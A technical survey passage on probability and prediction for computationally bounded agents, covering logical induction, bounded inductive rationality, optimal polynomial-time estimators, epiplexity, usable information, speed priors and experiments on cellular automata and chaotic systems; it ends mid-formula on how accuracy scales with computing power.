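In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out what consistent probabilities for logical sentences would look like. They are "coherent" if every theorem has probability 1 and P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ provably cannot both be true. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes coherent probabilities as the beliefs an agent could reach by thinking forever. No program can compute them for a theory that covers arithmetic, but a program can approach them by revising its probabilities as it runs. Abram Demski described such a program in 2012.

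Coherence in the limit allows almost any probabilities at a finite time. For example, a program could give every claim about a digit of pi a probability of 0, search for proofs, and change the 0 to a 1 when it finds one. Its probabilities would all end up correct, but until it had computed the digit it would give all ten values a probability of 0, so its log loss would be infinite. We could also require a probability of 1 for every theorem with a short enough proof, as Demski's program does, but that has no effect on claims whose proofs are too long to have been found.

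Garrabrant and colleagues therefore added conditions that the probabilities must meet before they reach their limit. Suppose a program f outputs 0 or 1, or never finishes. The claims "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1 even before anyone has run f(n). More generally, suppose a program can write out an endless list of groups of k sentences, with exactly one provably true sentence in each group. If the time it takes to reach the nth group is polynomial in n (at most some fixed power of n, such as n³), then the probabilities given to the nth group at the nth stage must have a total that approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

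Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 rules out the program that answers 0 to everything, but it still allows a probability of 0.91 for 7 and 0.01 for each other value. To arrive at 1/10 for each value, an agent also has to take account of frequencies.

### Sentences as shares

*Logical Induction* replaces the separate conditions with a single condition about betting. A share in a sentence φ pays a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell these shares. The days are stages of reasoning, and the agent can compute for longer on later days.

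The deductive process is a slow source of proofs that runs alongside the market. By day n it has produced a finite list of theorems D_n, for example all theorems of ordinary arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. It eventually settles every claim about a digit of pi, because a full record of the calculation is a proof. The agent must set good prices long before then.

A trader is a program that, on each day n, produces a trading strategy in time polynomial in n. The strategy turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. If a share of φ is cheaper than a share of "not not φ", the trader can buy the first and sell the second without any information about what φ means or whether it is true.

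Since most shares haven't paid out on a given day, their value is uncertain. The paper values a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the theorems in D_n have not yet ruled out. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment. The trader has gained at least $5, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved individually.

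Let T_i be the trades on day i and W(T_1 + … + T_n) their total value, including the money spent, under assignment W. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

{W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is consistent with D_n}

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and its possible gains grow forever. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

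For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader is never down by more than $10, and every share it buys after that brings a certain gain of 50 cents, so the market fails the criterion. The bookmaker who has computed one digit of pi does not make the market fail. A trader's program can include that digit, but the market passes as long as the profit from that one fact is finite. The criterion is therefore a Dutch book argument for bounded agents, and it covers only betting strategies that a program can compute quickly.

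### How the algorithm sets prices

Today's prices have to be ones from which the traders can't profit, but this can be impossible because the traders' orders depend on those prices. For example, suppose a trader buys the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. The trader profits at any price, because the sentence is true whenever it buys and false whenever it sells. *Logical Induction* therefore requires every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between.

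To find such prices for one trader, the algorithm considers a rule that adds to each price p the number of shares T(p) the trader would buy at the current prices, with sales counting as negative:

new price = p + T(p), cut off at 0 and 1.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain whether the sentences turn out true or false. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another as prices until it finds a set close enough to the unchanged prices that the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The trader's total gain therefore stays below a dollar.

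The algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one large trader, called a trading firm. For each trader k and each loss cap of b dollars, the firm includes a copy of the trader with that cap and a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weighted losses of all the copies add up to at most $2. If any one trader could gain without limit, the firm would too, because its total would be at least a fixed fraction of that trader's gains minus $2. The algorithm sets each day's prices to keep the firm's total gain below a dollar, so no trader can exploit the market.

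Suppose traders can buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a digit is a 7, and the market price p is used as the probability of a 7. One trader buys 3 × (0.1 − p) shares and another buys 0.5 − p, where a negative amount means selling. Their orders cancel when 0.8 − 4p = 0, so the price is 0.2, and the first trader sells 0.3 shares to the second. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the second trader loses an average of 3 cents per digit. As its budget shrinks, the cap on its losses forces it to trade less, and the price moves towards 0.1.

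### What the criterion guarantees

*Logical Induction* proves most of its results in the same way. If the prices lacked some desirable property, one could write a trader that exploits that flaw, which the criterion forbids.

For example, the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ), because if the price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6 any number of times. The limiting prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense.

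A stronger result is that prices can reflect a pattern before the proofs arrive. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞,

even if the proof of φ_n doesn't appear until some much later day. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each input n, the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write and has a proof, which consists of running the program. After enough cases, the prices of these claims on day n are close to 1, although running the program on input n might take until day 2^n. If they weren't, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 1 − ε, wait for the proof and collect at least ε. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

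The digits of pi require a different result, because no quick program can list the true claims about distant digits, as far as anyone knows. Let φ_n be the claim that the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that Ack(4, 4) has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. By day n, nobody will have computed the digit. Consider all the rules that could pick out an endless selection of these claims in polynomial time, using the market prices if they like. If every such selection has the same long-run fraction p of true claims, the claims are pseudorandom with frequency p, and the theorem is that

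P_n(φ_n) → p.

For these digits, p would be 1/10. If the price stayed below 1/10 − ε, a trader could buy every time and gain ε per share on average. The price of each claim still goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles it. This assumes that the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. Nobody has proved that, or even that a tenth of pi's digits are 7s.

If a tenth of the digits are 7s, assigning a probability of 0.1 to each claim that a digit is a 7 gives an average log loss of 0.469 bits per claim, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 0.5. An ideal forecast would have no loss, because each digit is already determined even if it hasn't been computed. Logical induction removes the part of the loss that comes from ignoring frequencies, but the rest remains until the digit is computed.

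Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose the price of φ_n on day n lies between 0.7 and 0.8 infinitely often. The fraction of true sentences among those cases may never settle, but if it does, it settles between 0.7 and 0.8. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster are true if one distant digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. An agent that cannot compute the digits should give each sentence a probability of 0.5, and a logical inductor's prices do approach 0.5. However, the latest cluster always makes up about 90% of the sentences so far. If the digits happened to alternate between even and odd, the fraction of true sentences after each cluster would be 100%, 9%, 91%, 9% and so on. The agent would look badly miscalibrated most of the time, even though its forecasts were the best it could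 make. The theorem guarantees only that the fraction comes close to the stated range again and again. The guarantee is stronger if a quick program can check earlier answers before the next forecast is due, because the average error then goes to zero.

Logical inductors also give probabilities to sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved. The prices of these sentences converge to values strictly between 0 and 1, and simpler sentences stay further from 0 and 1. If we add infinitely many new symbols that do not appear in the axioms, the limiting prices on strings of those symbols are at least a fixed multiple of Solomonoff's M, so in the limit the market has the inductive power of Solomonoff's predictor. Unlike M, the prices on any given day are computable.

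Gaifman had asked that an agent that has seen every instance of "for every x, such-and-such is true" become certain of the general statement. Logical induction does not have this property. A result by Will Sawin and Demski implies that no computable process can combine it with coherence in the limit.

### Why it is not a practical method

A convergence theorem of this kind shows that for any margin ε there is a day N after which the errors stay below ε, but it doesn't specify N. If we changed every price of a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a finite amount from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of bad days, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about the price on a particular day.

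Better mathematics could not supply a general bound either. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. We could then run two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, the limiting price is below 1, so the second succeeds. Together, the searches would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. Bounds may still be possible for narrower kinds of claims, and the paper lists the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

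The algorithm is also extremely slow. For every set of prices it tries, it checks every combination of "true" and "false" for the sentences in the firm's orders, and a hundred sentences have about 10^30 combinations. A home computer can calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi in less time than the algorithm would need to price it. Allowing only faster traders would reduce the work, but then the prices would reflect fewer patterns. The algorithm also has no way to select which questions to work on, so it doesn't address the value of computation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

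*Logical Induction* claims no practical use for its algorithm and compares it to Solomonoff induction, which is also impractical but has influenced practical methods. The comparison seems fair. The theory shows that a computable agent can have sensible probabilities for facts it has not worked out, but not how good those probabilities can be for a given amount of computing.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

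An agent usually needs probabilities in order to choose, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from the choices. An agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then sees the actual reward, a number between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. In one of the paper's examples, one option gives a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other gives 0.6 for certain. The only answer Bayesian decision theory provides is to calculate the digit, but a sensible agent that can't do so would take the 0.6.

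In their theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The set of hypotheses can be anything the agent is willing to consider, such as all programs that fit in eight megabytes. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. If e_t is its estimate in round t and r_t the reward, the average

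(1/T) × Σ (e_t − r_t), for t from 1 to T,

must not stay above zero as T grows.

The other condition applies to any hypothesis that infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates. To justify rejecting the hypothesis, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over those test rounds, of the actual reward minus the predicted reward. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

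Suppose that in round t the agent can take either the 2^t-th binary digit of pi or a known amount x_t, and that it can't predict the digits. A hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.7 falls short by 0.2 per test on average, so after a hundred tests its record is about −20 and the agent can reject it. A hypothesis that promises 0.49 for the digit gains 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for promises closer to 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends x_t and promises exactly x_t has a record of zero, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x_t too. Its estimates are therefore at least the larger of 0.5 and x_t, up to an error that vanishes. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the digit when x_t is below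 0.5 and take x_t when x_t is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

If x_t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this policy earns 0.625 per round. An agent that always took the digit, or always took x_t, would earn 0.5. An agent that could compute every digit in time would earn 0.75, so the lack of computing power still reduces the average reward by 0.125.

The theory also covers decisions in which the agent's own choice affects what the options are worth. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this decision and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance, which leads to a contradiction. If it was going to choose A, B would be worth 1 and it should choose B, but if it was going to choose B, B would be worth 0 and it should choose A. A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this contradiction because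 it only compares promises with the rewards it receives. A hypothesis that recommends B and promises 1 receives 0 in every test, while one that recommends A and promises 0.5 always receives 0.5, so the agent learns to choose A almost every time. Logical induction handles sentences about its own prices, but it gives no such guarantee about what an agent earns. Because the theory covers decisions of this kind, it can also be applied to strategic play between bounded learners.

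The agent gets no probabilities for statements that don't affect its rewards. It also pursues only the current round's reward, regardless of the effect on later rounds. Its guarantees are about the long run, so it need not treat the digits of pi as a 50–50 gamble at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that nobody can do much better in general. In their view, no theory can tell an agent how best to use ten hours on a particular computer for every possible problem, or at what odds to bet on an open conjecture.

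### The best estimate in polynomial time

Another approach is to fix the kind of question and ask for the most accurate estimate within a time limit. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces it with a car's licence plate, 7614829. A friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. About one in ln(7614829) ≈ 15.8 numbers of this size is prime. The number is odd, which doubles the probability, and mental arithmetic shows that it is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 24% (Kosoy rounds along the way and gets 22%). Betting that the number is prime is worthwhile if the probability is above 1/11, or 9%. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet would have lost, but it was still a good one for someone without time for more arithmetic.

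Why is 24% a better answer than the 6% that one gets from the size alone? Both are reasonable averages over a class of numbers, but the 24% uses more of what a quick calculation can reveal. Kosoy turns this into a definition. Choose a yes-or-no question and, for each size k, a probability distribution over the inputs x. Let A(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P, which runs in time polynomial in k, is optimal if for every other polynomial-time estimator Q

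E[(P(x) − A(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − A(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on. The quantity on each side is the expected Brier score. So an optimal estimator can be wrong often, as long as no other program of the permitted kind does noticeably better.

Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some technical conditions they are calibrated, the estimates for two mutually exclusive events add up to the estimate for either one happening, and dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives the estimate for A given B. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem are also equivalent in a precise sense. Two logical inductors, however, can assign different limiting probabilities to an undecidable sentence, because the logical induction criterion keeps these probabilities strictly between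 0 and 1 but doesn't fix their values.

The product of two large random primes determines whether the smaller prime ends in 3. But primes of this size end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, and the last digit of the product doesn't help. If no quick program can find a better clue, the optimal estimate for such a program is 1/4 every time, with an expected Brier score of 0.19. Kosoy proves a similar result, with 1/2 in place of 1/4, under the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are quick to compute, but no quick program can reverse them, and cryptography relies on them.

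Proving that a given estimator is optimal is hard for the same reason, since it requires showing that no quick program does better. For a somewhat looser definition of negligible error, Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator always exists if the program can receive a short string of "advice" for each size of question. The proof puts the best short program for that size into the advice. It doesn't show how to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal chess program had the same difficulty.

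For some problems the estimator can find the program itself. Questions about products of primes, for example, can be generated with known answers by choosing the primes and multiplying them. The estimator generates many such questions, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and applies the one with the smallest total squared error to the real question. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits. Kosoy's construction would test each on 20⁴ = 160,000 examples, which takes more than 300 billion runs. Most useful programs are longer than 20 bits, so the method is no more practical than logical induction.

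The theories differ on which questions should be given a probability. Kosoy doubts that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful one (a perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors). A bet on the licence plate ends as soon as someone does the division, but a bet on odd perfect numbers might never end, and the statement doesn't come with a distribution of similar questions. Logical induction assigns it a probability anyway and adjusts that probability as related theorems are proved, which is roughly how mathematicians use partial evidence for a conjecture. But if nobody ever settles the statement, there is no way to score the probability's accuracy. Kosoy's restriction excludes few of the questions faced by a predictor that has to forecast what programs will do within a known time. In exchange, the estimator's accuracy on large enough inputs is close to the best that any program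 with a polynomial time limit can achieve.

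## What stays unpredictable at a given computing budget

Kosoy's optimal estimator does about as well as any fast program can, but on some questions no fast program does well. Suppose a computer produces a million bits from a secret 256-bit key. Anyone with the key can quickly reproduce every bit. A predictor with unlimited computing power could do the same without the key, by trying every key until one reproduced the first few hundred bits. A predictor with a realistic computing budget and no key can't distinguish the bits from a million coin tosses.

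Shannon entropy, the H in the earlier division of log loss, measures how much remains unpredictable to a predictor with unlimited computing power. For a predictor with limited computing power, the measure must also depend on its computing budget.

### A code in two parts

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, base such a measure on the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits that describe the model. With a good code, an outcome the model gives probability p takes log(1/p) bits, so the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model equals the model's total log loss.

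Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A program that treats heads and tails as equally likely is very short, but encoding the tosses with it takes 10,000 bits. A program that gives heads a probability of 0.9 might be 20 bits longer, and encoding the tosses with it takes only about 4,690 bits on average. With 30 tosses, the longer program would save about 16 bits of data, which is less than the 20 bits it adds.

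Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. Let X be a random string of n bits. A program P is admissible if, within T steps, it can compute the probability it gives to any such string and can also draw a random string from the same distribution. Let P* be the admissible program that minimizes

|P| + E[log(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the average is over X. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that a predictor with this budget can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what stays unpredictable. A string of fair coin tosses has a high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that is equally likely to be 010101… or 101010… has very little of either.

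The total, S_T + H_T, never rises as T grows, because every program that finishes within a shorter time limit also finishes within a longer one. But S_T and H_T can each rise or fall. Suppose the best program under a short limit is 1,000 bits long and predicts the data perfectly, and a longer limit allows a 100-bit program that leaves 200 bits unpredicted. The total falls from 1,000 bits to 300, while the time-bounded entropy, H_T, rises from 0 to 200. If programs were chosen for accuracy alone, the 1,000-bit program would still be chosen.

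### Pseudorandom numbers

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a random seed into a longer output that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this condition exactly when no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance.

The seed determines the whole output, so the Shannon entropy of the output is only k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial time limit the time-bounded entropy satisfies

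n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c,

where c is a constant, and that the epiplexity is at most c + nε. With k = 256 and n = 1,000,000, the Shannon entropy is 256 bits, while the time-bounded entropy is close to a million. The output contains almost no structure that a fast predictor could learn, although a short program produced it. To find the seed by trial, a predictor would have to go through up to 2^256, or about 10^77, candidates. At a billion billion candidates a second, this would take about 10^59 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

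The proof turns any fast program P into a test. A string passes if P encodes it in n − t bits or fewer, which means giving it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(n−t) of the 2^n strings can pass. A string of real coin tosses therefore passes with a probability of at most 2^−t, or about one in a thousand for t = 10. The generator's outputs must pass almost as rarely, because otherwise the test would distinguish them from coin tosses. P therefore rarely saves many bits, and on average it saves at most about 1 + nε bits.

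The theorem is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as k grows and gives no exact figure for k = 256. For any fixed k, trying every seed takes a fixed number of steps, which counts as polynomial time however large the number is. The theorem also assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. They do if one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

Some older measures would class the million bits as simple, because the generator and the seed together describe them in a few hundred bits and reproduce them quickly. But only someone who has the seed can use that description, and a predictor has to choose its model before learning the seed. Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Computational relative entropy*, trace the idea of an entropy for limited observers back to Yao, who measured how far data can be compressed when both compression and decompression must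 be efficient. Finzi and colleagues mainly add a way to separate the structure in the data from the randomness.

### Information that processing makes usable

In Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality states that no calculation on X can increase the information X contains about Y. This seems to conflict with ordinary experience, since people calculate to predict better.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve the conflict by fixing a family V of predictors that the agent is able to use. Each predictor f in V turns an observation x into probabilities f[x] for Y. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest expected log loss in the family:

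H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[x](Y)].

The usable information, or V-information, is how much seeing X reduces this loss, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose X is two tosses of a fair coin, Y is whether they match, and the predictors in V use only the first toss. The Shannon information X carries about Y is one bit, because the two tosses together determine whether they match. The usable information is zero, because the first toss alone leaves the odds of a match at 50–50. If someone replaces the first toss with the answer, the usable information rises to one bit, while the Shannon information stays at one bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any new information.

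Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's terms, it contains as much information about its subject as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a program that analyses ordinary language can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

Usable information, unlike Shannon information, also depends on which of two things is being predicted from the other. Two large primes are much more useful for predicting their product than the product is for predicting the primes. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final board, which anyone can work out by following the moves. The other gave the final board first, so the models had to infer how the game had reached it. The formats did not differ at small computing budgets, but at larger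 ones the board-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The models trained on it had a harder task and learned more from it. After some further training, they were also better at judging which side was ahead in a position.

V-entropy limits how long a predictor runs, but not the time needed to find it. Finzi and colleagues object that the best predictor in the family V may therefore be impossible to obtain in practice. Suppose a sender encrypts every message with the same 256-bit key, and V contains all fast programs. One of them has the key built in and decrypts everything, so the V-entropy is low even if a predictor has no way of discovering the key. Finzi and colleagues' own formal definition has a similar weakness, because building in the key adds only about 256 bits to a program, which is little if there are many messages. Their experimental estimates avoid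 this weakness by counting training time.

### The time it takes to find a pattern

Leonid Levin described a general method for finding a program that solves a given problem. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with the example of two algorithms, when nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search extends this to all programs and gives a program of length l a share 2^(−l) of the computing time. With a suitable encoding of programs, the shares add up to at most one.

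*The New AI* describes how a computer can search in rounds for a program that gives a right answer. In a round with a total of N steps, the computer runs each program of l bits for up to 2^(−l) × N steps and checks any answer. If no answer is right, it doubles N and starts again. A program that needs t steps, including the check, finishes once N reaches 2^l × t. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, N must reach about a billion.

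| Program length | Steps the program needs | Steps to find it | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,000 | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 20 bits | 1,000,000 | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | 1,000 | 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 256 bits | 1,000 | 10^80 | 4 × 10^63 years |

Adding one bit to a program's length doubles the search time, and so does doubling its running time. The logarithm of the search time is therefore roughly l + log t, where l is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. The smallest value of this sum among programs that produce a string is the string's Levin complexity.

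Like Kosoy's search through short programs, Levin search is rarely practical, because most useful programs are too long to find this way in a reasonable time. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* avoids the factor 2^l by also searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and by running only one fast program for any significant time. It adds a fixed amount of time instead, but *The New AI* points out that this can also be too large to be practical. People and trained models find longer programs only because their prior knowledge narrows the search.

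Levin search also needs a quick way to check an answer, which a predictor doesn't have until the event happens. It can check a program against past data, but many programs fit the past and disagree about the future. One could weight them all by length, as Solomonoff's M does, but M ignores running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior takes both into account. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that gives a string x the weight

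S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x),

where the sum is over programs p that produce x, and time(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Suppose two programs fit the data. One is 20 bits long and takes a million steps, and the other is 25 bits long and takes 1,000 steps. M gives the shorter program 32 times as much weight as the faster one. The speed prior gives the faster program about 31 times as much weight as the shorter one.

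Filan and colleagues proved that if a program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors made by a predictor based on S grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the sequence's length. The predictor would therefore eventually learn to predict even the output of a pseudorandom generator. This doesn't contradict the theorem on such generators, because the predictor isn't fast. S is computable, unlike M, but their method for computing it takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n), and they showed that no method can compute it in polynomial time.

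*Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, which proposed an early version of the speed prior, justifies it by assuming that the process that generates the world also has limited resources. Anything that takes n steps to compute should then have a prior probability inversely proportional to n. A predictor with a small computing budget has good reason not to run slow programs, but its small budget isn't evidence that what it is predicting is fast to compute.

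### What neural networks learned from cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells and trained language models of various sizes to predict the row 48 steps later from the starting row. They compared three rules:

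- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, and the pattern has simply moved 48 places. The models learned this quickly, with little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy.
- Under rule 30, each cell copies its left neighbour, then flips the result if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. The models made no progress, so the estimated time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was negligible.
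- Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1. The models improved slowly throughout training. The time-bounded entropy was moderate and the epiplexity was high.

In all three cases the starting row determines the answer, so all of the models' loss comes from the gap between their forecasts and the ideal forecast.

The epiplexity figures are estimates from the training process. In the simpler of two methods, Finzi and colleagues add up how far the loss on each new example exceeds the final loss. The total is small for a model that learns nothing or learns everything at once, and large for one that keeps improving. A more rigorous method trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model and adds up the differences between their predictions. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, although the two tend to rank datasets similarly. *Compositional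 Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally provides a signal that takes little compute and can guide a model during training.

Despite the experiment's result for rule 30, the final row is predictable at the computing budget the models used. An ordinary program can calculate it exactly with 64 × 48 = 3,072 look-ups in a table of eight entries, far less arithmetic than the models performed. The formal definition considers every admissible program, so the time-bounded entropy at that budget would be close to zero. Finzi and colleagues mention their restriction to one type of network as a source of error, but expect that it usually has little effect on comparisons between datasets. For rule 30, the effect is large. The experiment shows what these networks could learn when they had to give the final row directly, without writing down the intermediate steps.

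In another of their experiments, some models predicted a rule 54 row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out every fourth row on the way. At small budgets the direct models had the shorter total code, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning about gliders, small patterns that travel along the row, and how they collide. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these models had learned the simple rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. A predictor without enough computing power to simulate a target may therefore need a more complicated model than one that can simulate it. Writing out fewer intermediate rows gave no advantage over direct prediction, probably because each jump was still too long.

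With eight steps of rule 30, a model could predict the later row from the earlier one as well as the Shannon entropy allows, but it fell short of that limit when predicting the earlier row from the later one. In a related test with four steps and 32 cells, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five cells of the starting row. The models eventually reached the ideal loss of one bit per hidden cell, but the computing they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This fits a strategy of trying all 2^h ways of filling in h hidden cells and discarding those that disagree with the final row as its cells are revealed.

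### Chaos and forecast horizons

In these experiments, the models knew the rule's exact starting row unless the researchers hid part of it. A weather forecaster knows the starting state only approximately, and small errors in it grow. A deterministic system is chaotic if tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially until the states have nothing in common. If the error doubles every day, a starting error ε becomes

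ε × 2^d

after d days. A starting error of 0.001 reaches 1.024 after ten days. If an error of 1 makes the forecast useless, the forecast horizon is about ten days. A horizon of twenty days requires a starting error of about 0.000001. Every ten further days require a starting error about a thousand times smaller.

The error can come from the measurement or from the calculation. Measurement error is missing information, so a faster computer can't remove it. Numerical error comes from rounding. The usual format keeps about 16 decimal digits, so an initial rounding error of about 10^−16 would take about 53 days to reach 1. If the measurement is accurate only to 0.001, the horizon is still about ten days, however many digits the computer uses. With a perfect measurement, doubling the number of digits would roughly double the horizon. Each step would take only a few times as long to compute, whereas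 extending the horizon by ten days through better measurement requires a thousandfold improvement in accuracy. So when the laws and the starting state are known exactly, chaos is much easier to overcome by computing than a pseudorandom generator is. Real forecasts also contain model errors, such as those from clouds too small for the model's grid, which extra digits don't remove.

A forecaster can tell rounding error from measurement error by rerunning the calculation. If the forecast changes when the computer uses more digits but starts from the same state, rounding is affecting the result. If it changes only when the forecaster varies the starting state within the range of measurement error, the forecaster needs better measurements.

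Finzi and colleagues studied what can still be learned beyond the horizon in the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived in 1963 from a simplified model of moving air. Small errors in the system's state grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each Lyapunov time. In a simulation with a fixed number of digits, unpredictable bits therefore replace about 1.44 of the bits determined by the starting state in each Lyapunov time.

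In one experiment, a language model was given the starting state, with each coordinate rounded to 10 bits, and trained to predict the first 10 bits of the state 30 Lyapunov times later. A small error grows by a factor of about 10^13 over that time, so the information in the rounded starting state runs out long before the end. A second model was trained to predict the later state without seeing the starting state. The two models had nearly the same loss and estimated epiplexity, so the starting state was no help.

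Over time, the Lorenz system visits some states far more often than others, and its states form a shape like a butterfly's wings. Points drawn from the language model's forecasts still reproduced this distribution reasonably well. The input was too coarse for more computing to recover the exact path, so even an ideal predictor with the same input would have had to rely on roughly these long-run frequencies. Learning the frequencies does take computing power, because the shape is not obvious from the equations and takes long simulations to discover. Beyond the horizon, a forecaster should therefore use the long-run frequencies instead of trusting a single simulated path. A simulated path ends at one precise state, and giving that state a high probability leads to a very large log loss whenever the system is somewhere else.

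## Measured gains in accuracy from more computation

Few real predictors gain as much accuracy from extra computation as a forecaster of a perfectly known chaotic system. In several fields, each equal gain in accuracy has required a several-fold increase in computing power. When language models reason for longer before they answer, their accuracy usually improves at first, then levels off, and in some experiments falls.

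### Chess, Go and the weather

Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They attribute about half or more of the improvement in each field to computing power, together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it. Each extra unit of computing power had a tiny effect, but the number of units grew enormously. Since 1990, computing power in these fields has grown by between 38% and 145% a year, enough to increase it tenfold in about seven years at the lower rate and about two and a half years at the higher rate.

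A rough description of this pattern is

accuracy = a + b log C,

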